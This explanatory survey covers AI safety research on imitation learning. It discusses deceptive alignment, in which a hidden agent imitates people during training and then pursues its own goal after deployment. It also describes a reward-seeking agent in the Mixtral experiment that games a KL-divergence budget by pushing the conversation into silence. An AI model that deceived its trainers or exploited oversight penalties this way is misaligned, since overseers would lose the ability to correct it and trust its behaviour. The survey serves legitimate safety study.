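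Christiano argued in 2016 that a powerful predictor, which considers a huge range of explanations for its data, might take seriously the possibility that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data on purpose. These beings would copy human behaviour exactly until a well-timed "mistake" served their interests, so the explanation fits all past data. Cohen and Hutter reply that it contains an unnecessary step, because the beings have to choose a world to copy, perhaps at random from all the important and exploitable ones. A hypothesis in which the data come directly from a world drawn from the same set explains the past equally well without the beings, so it is simpler and should get more weight.

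Hubinger and colleagues described another possibility in 2019, deceptive alignment, in which training produces a network that contains an agent with its own goal. The agent works out that training would change its parameters if it predicted badly, so it imitates people well during training and pursues its own goal after deployment. Researchers can't use the training data to tell this network from an honest imitator.

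Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concern reinforcement learning. One reason they give for doubting that the argument applies to imitators is that the hidden agent would have to believe its choices affect a world that continues after the next parameter update, although it has never observed such an effect. A simpler belief, that its choices affect only the computation around it, explains all its experience. They argue that even an agent with detailed knowledge of the Earth would need added complexity to model how each choice it might make would change the Earth. They reply in much the same way to Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a predictor needs a goal-directed part to manage its attention, and that this part might seize resources to predict better.

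Cohen and Hutter's second reason is that training should gradually remove the hidden agent. The network must contain a part that computes what a human would do, because that is the network's output during training. The agent only passes this output on, and a component that always did so would work just as well. Training should therefore replace the agent or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter don't present this as a decisive refutation, because it depends on the network's architecture and becomes more complicated if the two parts share parameters.

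An unusual prompt can also lead a language model away from ordinary human behaviour. In a story that Branwen published in 2022, a model starts to treat its own recent output as the beginning of a tale about a superintelligent AI, and continues the tale. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model would then be imitating a human author, and no human author can write a plan that would actually take over the world. By this argument, the model could still plan ordinary crimes, because a human writer could.

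### Imitating people who learn

People learn over months and years, and an imitator may not be able to copy that. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines a network trained to copy a program as it learns a video game from scratch over a million steps. The developers then freeze the copy's parameters. The original gets better by changing its own parameters, and Byrnes doubts that the frozen copy could reproduce millions of steps of such changes. He also expects a language model to be good at imitating a person before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not at imitating the month of learning in a way that would carry over to a new field.

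Commenters objected that a model can write notes for itself and read them later. Byrnes replied that notes on an entirely new field would be as unintelligible to the model as a textbook, because its parameters wouldn't have changed. He proposed training a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks and seeing whether it can make further progress. He said nobody had done this experiment.

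If he is right, the third premise fails over long periods, but the failure makes the imitator less capable and probably less dangerous. He worries about how developers will respond. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), grants that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't. He expects developers who want to go far beyond human data to turn to methods that search for whatever actions achieve a goal, and he thinks these methods produce ruthlessness unless someone finds a way to prevent it. One commenter suggested that a goal-seeking system built on top of human imitation might keep human-like goals.

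Developers usually train a language model to predict human text and then train it further with reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter's argument about pure imitators doesn't directly apply to the resulting model.

### Keeping a reward-seeking agent close to an imitator

One way to combine reward with imitation is to penalise the agent for acting differently from an imitator of trusted people. This is meant to let the agent improve at its task without doing anything those people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach can fail in new situations even if the imitator is an ideal learner.

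The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*. If the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the imitator gives it probability $\beta(a)$, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

An agent that always takes an action to which the imitator gives a probability of 1% incurs a penalty of 4.6 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the imitator gives the action a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite, which is why it looks suitable for safety. Cohen and colleagues show that a penalty based on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, would be worse. Under that penalty, the agent takes an action more often than the imitator only if the action maximises the reward, even when the imitator is perfect. If the reward is flawed, those may be the wrong actions.

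The weakness of the KL penalty is that the imitator is only an estimate of the person. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the imitator assigns pressing it a probability of 1%. This is very accurate by the standards of imitation training, because it adds only about 0.01 nats to the loss on the person's actions. An agent that also presses the button 1% of the time receives no penalty, although its KL divergence from the actual person is infinite.

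### Why a strange behaviour can cost so little

Cohen and colleagues analyse a Bayesian imitator. It assigns a weight to each of many hypotheses about how the person behaves, and shifts weight toward those that predict the recorded actions well. The hypotheses are all possible programs, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its starting weight. No real computer can run this method, known as Solomonoff induction, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded prediction.

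Every hypothesis about the corridor expert has a longer version that adds an instruction to push against the far wall forever once inside the side room. Both predict all hundred runs equally well, so the recordings can't change the ratio of their weights. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, about $2^{-20}$ of the imitator's total weight, or one part in a million, stays with wall-pushing no matter how many more corridor runs are recorded.

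An imitator acting alone would follow this behaviour about once in a million visits to the room. That is rare, though among a million independent copies that each entered once, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did. An agent that seeks reward can choose the behaviour deliberately, for example because a flaw in the reward pays for it. Suppose the imitator's other hypotheses give each push a probability of 1/10. The imitator's probability for $n$ pushes in a row is then about

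$$2^{-20}+10^{-n}$$

and the agent's total cost is minus the logarithm of this number. The table compares it with the cost if the imitator had no wall-pushing hypothesis.

| Pushes | Cost in nats | Cost without the wall-pushing hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 13.8 | 16.1 |
| 1,000 | 13.9 | 2,303 |

The penalty levels off because the imitator counts each push as evidence about the expert. After seven pushes, it gives about 90% of its weight to the hypothesis that the expert pushes in the side room, so further pushes add almost no penalty.

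The theorem that Cohen and colleagues prove has the same structure. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, $U$ the agent's measure of success and $\xi$ the imitator. Once $E$ happens, there is a policy $\pi$ as close as we like to the best possible score with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<\frac{d+K(U)+K(E)+K(c)}{\log 2}$$

$K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, $c$ sets how high the policy has to score, and $d$ is a constant for the remaining code, such as the search for a good policy. The proof shows that the imitator gives the behaviour at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the agent's probability, where $\Delta$ is the numerator. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats. For 20 bits, this is 20 × 0.693, or 13.9 nats, as in the table. The printed theorem divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, which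 gives a looser but still correct limit of 28.9 nats.

The bound includes neither the length of the run nor the amount of training data. With more data, fewer simple events are left that haven't happened, so the next unprecedented one tends to take more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also wait, imitating people and using almost none of its budget until something new happens, and then use the rest.

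The 20 bits are only an illustration. A program that plans for high reward in the real world would probably be longer, and each additional 100 bits raises the limit by 69 nats, so a tight enough budget could still prevent the behaviour. In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter questioned whether imitation is the weaker guide in new situations, since an agent that can extrapolate from past rewards can perhaps extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards carry over further, because we can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if we would never have taken the steps that led to it.

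### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the theory on Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. In each conversation, the agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote a student's. A separate model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. Mixtral also served as the imitator, by predicting the teacher's lines.

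A fixed penalty per token (a word or word fragment) didn't work well. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the penalty could stop affecting its behavior, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built in a limit of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

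With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. These agents also removed the blank lines between messages to fit more replies into the conversation. The first few silences used most of the budget, and staying silent after that used very little. With 10 nats, the agents couldn't force the student into silence, but they still used almost the whole budget moving the conversation in that direction.

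Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total divergence budget. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore not very reassuring, because a single early switch in behavior can change the rest of a long conversation.

They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare transcripts. The original Mixtral teacher won 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% with the 10-nat agents. The 10-nat agents beat the 20-nat agents in 82% of comparisons.

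A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn something the imitator does in one conversation out of about 22,000 into something the agent does every time. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would keep answering with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, but they didn't check the data. The experiment shows that an agent can redirect a real language model into a simple, unhelpful pattern within a small budget, but it doesn't test the theory's claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. The agent also didn't have to wait for a new situation, because several empty messages in a row probably made the conversation unlike most of Mixtral's training data.

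Cohen and colleagues wrote in both the 2024 preprint and the 2025 publication that all leading language models used such a penalty. It is unclear whether that is still true in late 2026, because the leading developers don't publish their full training methods. Dropping the penalty would not solve the problem, since the agent would then have even less reason to stay close to human behaviour.

### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

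As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues recommend an imitator that underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability as its chance of asking a person for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for settings where the agent can't restart after a mistake, even in training.

At each step, the imitator ranks its hypotheses by their current weights $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots$ and keeps the plausible ones. The hypothesis in position $n$ stays on the list if

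$$w_n\ge\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w_m$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that the engineer chooses. For each action, the imitator looks up the lowest probability that any listed hypothesis gives it, and takes the action with that probability. If the listed hypotheses disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remainder, $\theta$, as its probability of asking the demonstrator to choose.

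Suppose two hypotheses about the corridor expert have weights of 60% and 40%, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. In the corridor, both assign 85% to forward and 5% to each other action. The minimum probabilities add up to 1, so the robot never asks. In the side room, the first hypothesis still assigns 85% to forward, but the second assigns 85% to back. The minimum probability of each of the four actions is then 5%. These add up to 20%, so the robot asks the other 80% of the time. If the expert answers "back" twice, the weight of the first hypothesis falls to about 0.5%, which is below $\alpha$, and it drops off the list. The robot then steps back 85% of the time and no longer asks in that room.

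While the true hypothesis is on the list, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action by itself. If the demonstrator would never push against the wall, the imitator has zero probability of doing so by itself. The chance that the true hypothesis ever leaves the list is at most $\alpha$ divided by its starting weight. With a starting weight of $2^{-20}$ and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-8}$, this bound is about 1%.

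If the demonstrator takes an action with probability $p$ and the imitator asks with probability $\theta$, the total probability of that action is at most $p+\theta p$, with up to $p$ from the imitator acting alone and $\theta p$ from the times it asks. If a robot's probability of asking never exceeds 1%, it can raise the chance of any event over 100 steps by a factor of at most $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator would then have less than a three-in-a-million chance under the robot, as long as the true hypothesis stays on the list and the environment responds the same way to the robot and the demonstrator.

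The guarantee for a whole lifetime is much weaker, because the robot may have to ask often at first. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{3}\right]\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $w$ the true hypothesis's starting weight. Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking has to fall toward zero, although the total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, the robot might ask with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$. That would be about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

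With four actions and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above, the right-hand side is about $10^{32}$, so the theorem would still hold if the robot asked at every step for longer than any machine will run. By the corresponding theorem about unlikely events, an event's probability under the imitator goes to zero as its probability under the demonstrator does. For these values and a run of 100 steps, however, this theorem gives a useful bound only for events with a probability below roughly $e^{-10^{12}}$ under the demonstrator.

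In a simulated example, the imitator did far better than these worst-case limits. It had to learn how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste. The imitator considered 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit. The theoretical limit on the sum of cubes in this example is about $10^{50}$ if all hypotheses start with equal weight.

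The same imitator can serve as the reference for the KL penalty. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the person's, so an agent diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the person. Wall-pushing then incurs an infinite penalty if the person would never do it, however simple the behaviour is. The agent must now avoid anything the person *might* never do, which is stricter than avoiding only what the person is known never to do.

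### What asking for help requires

Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently, and the 2025 paper has no experiment with it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of several trained models might approximate the list of plausible hypotheses. But they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. The copies of a robot arm's policy tended to share mistakes, which supports their caution.

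The guarantees also assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly true, and that the engineer can set $\alpha$ well below the true hypothesis's starting weight without knowing which hypothesis it is. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more hypotheses on the list, so the imitator is safer but queries a human more often. Cohen and colleagues add that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people. If no action is acceptable and nobody is there to answer a query, the agent has to be able to do nothing, which is dangerous for a car in traffic.

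In an unprecedented situation, the demonstrator may not know the right answer either. The theorems compare the imitator with what the demonstrator would have done, so they don't rule out serious mistakes that the demonstrator would also make. The earlier worry about people in extreme circumstances was similar, but a person asked at the time can at least take in the new situation and consult others.

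Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe several practical systems that ask for help, all tested in environments that restart. In simulated driving, Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a program to predict the learner's error, and the learner asked for help whenever the predicted error crossed a threshold. Menda and colleagues (2019) also handed control to the expert when an ensemble of policies disagreed. Hoque and colleagues (2021) kept the expert in charge until the predicted error fell below a second, lower threshold. This required more answers from the expert but fewer interruptions, which is easier for someone with other work to do.

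More recent theoretical work studies when asking a mentor for help is enough to keep an agent safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score each step by the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake and multiply these chances over the whole run. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step therefore has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, their algorithm can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. Both the remaining gap and the rate of questions approach zero as the run gets longer.

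*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the agent ask its mentor for help unless the current state is close to relevant states it has already asked about. This rule is much easier to compute than a comparison of all plausible programs, but it depends on a good measure of closeness. A few loose screws on a table could make the state look new, so a robot would ask for help even if every plausible hypothesis about the mentor predicted the same action. A robot that asks only when its hypotheses predict different actions would carry on, but it would be right to do so only if those hypotheses included the true one.
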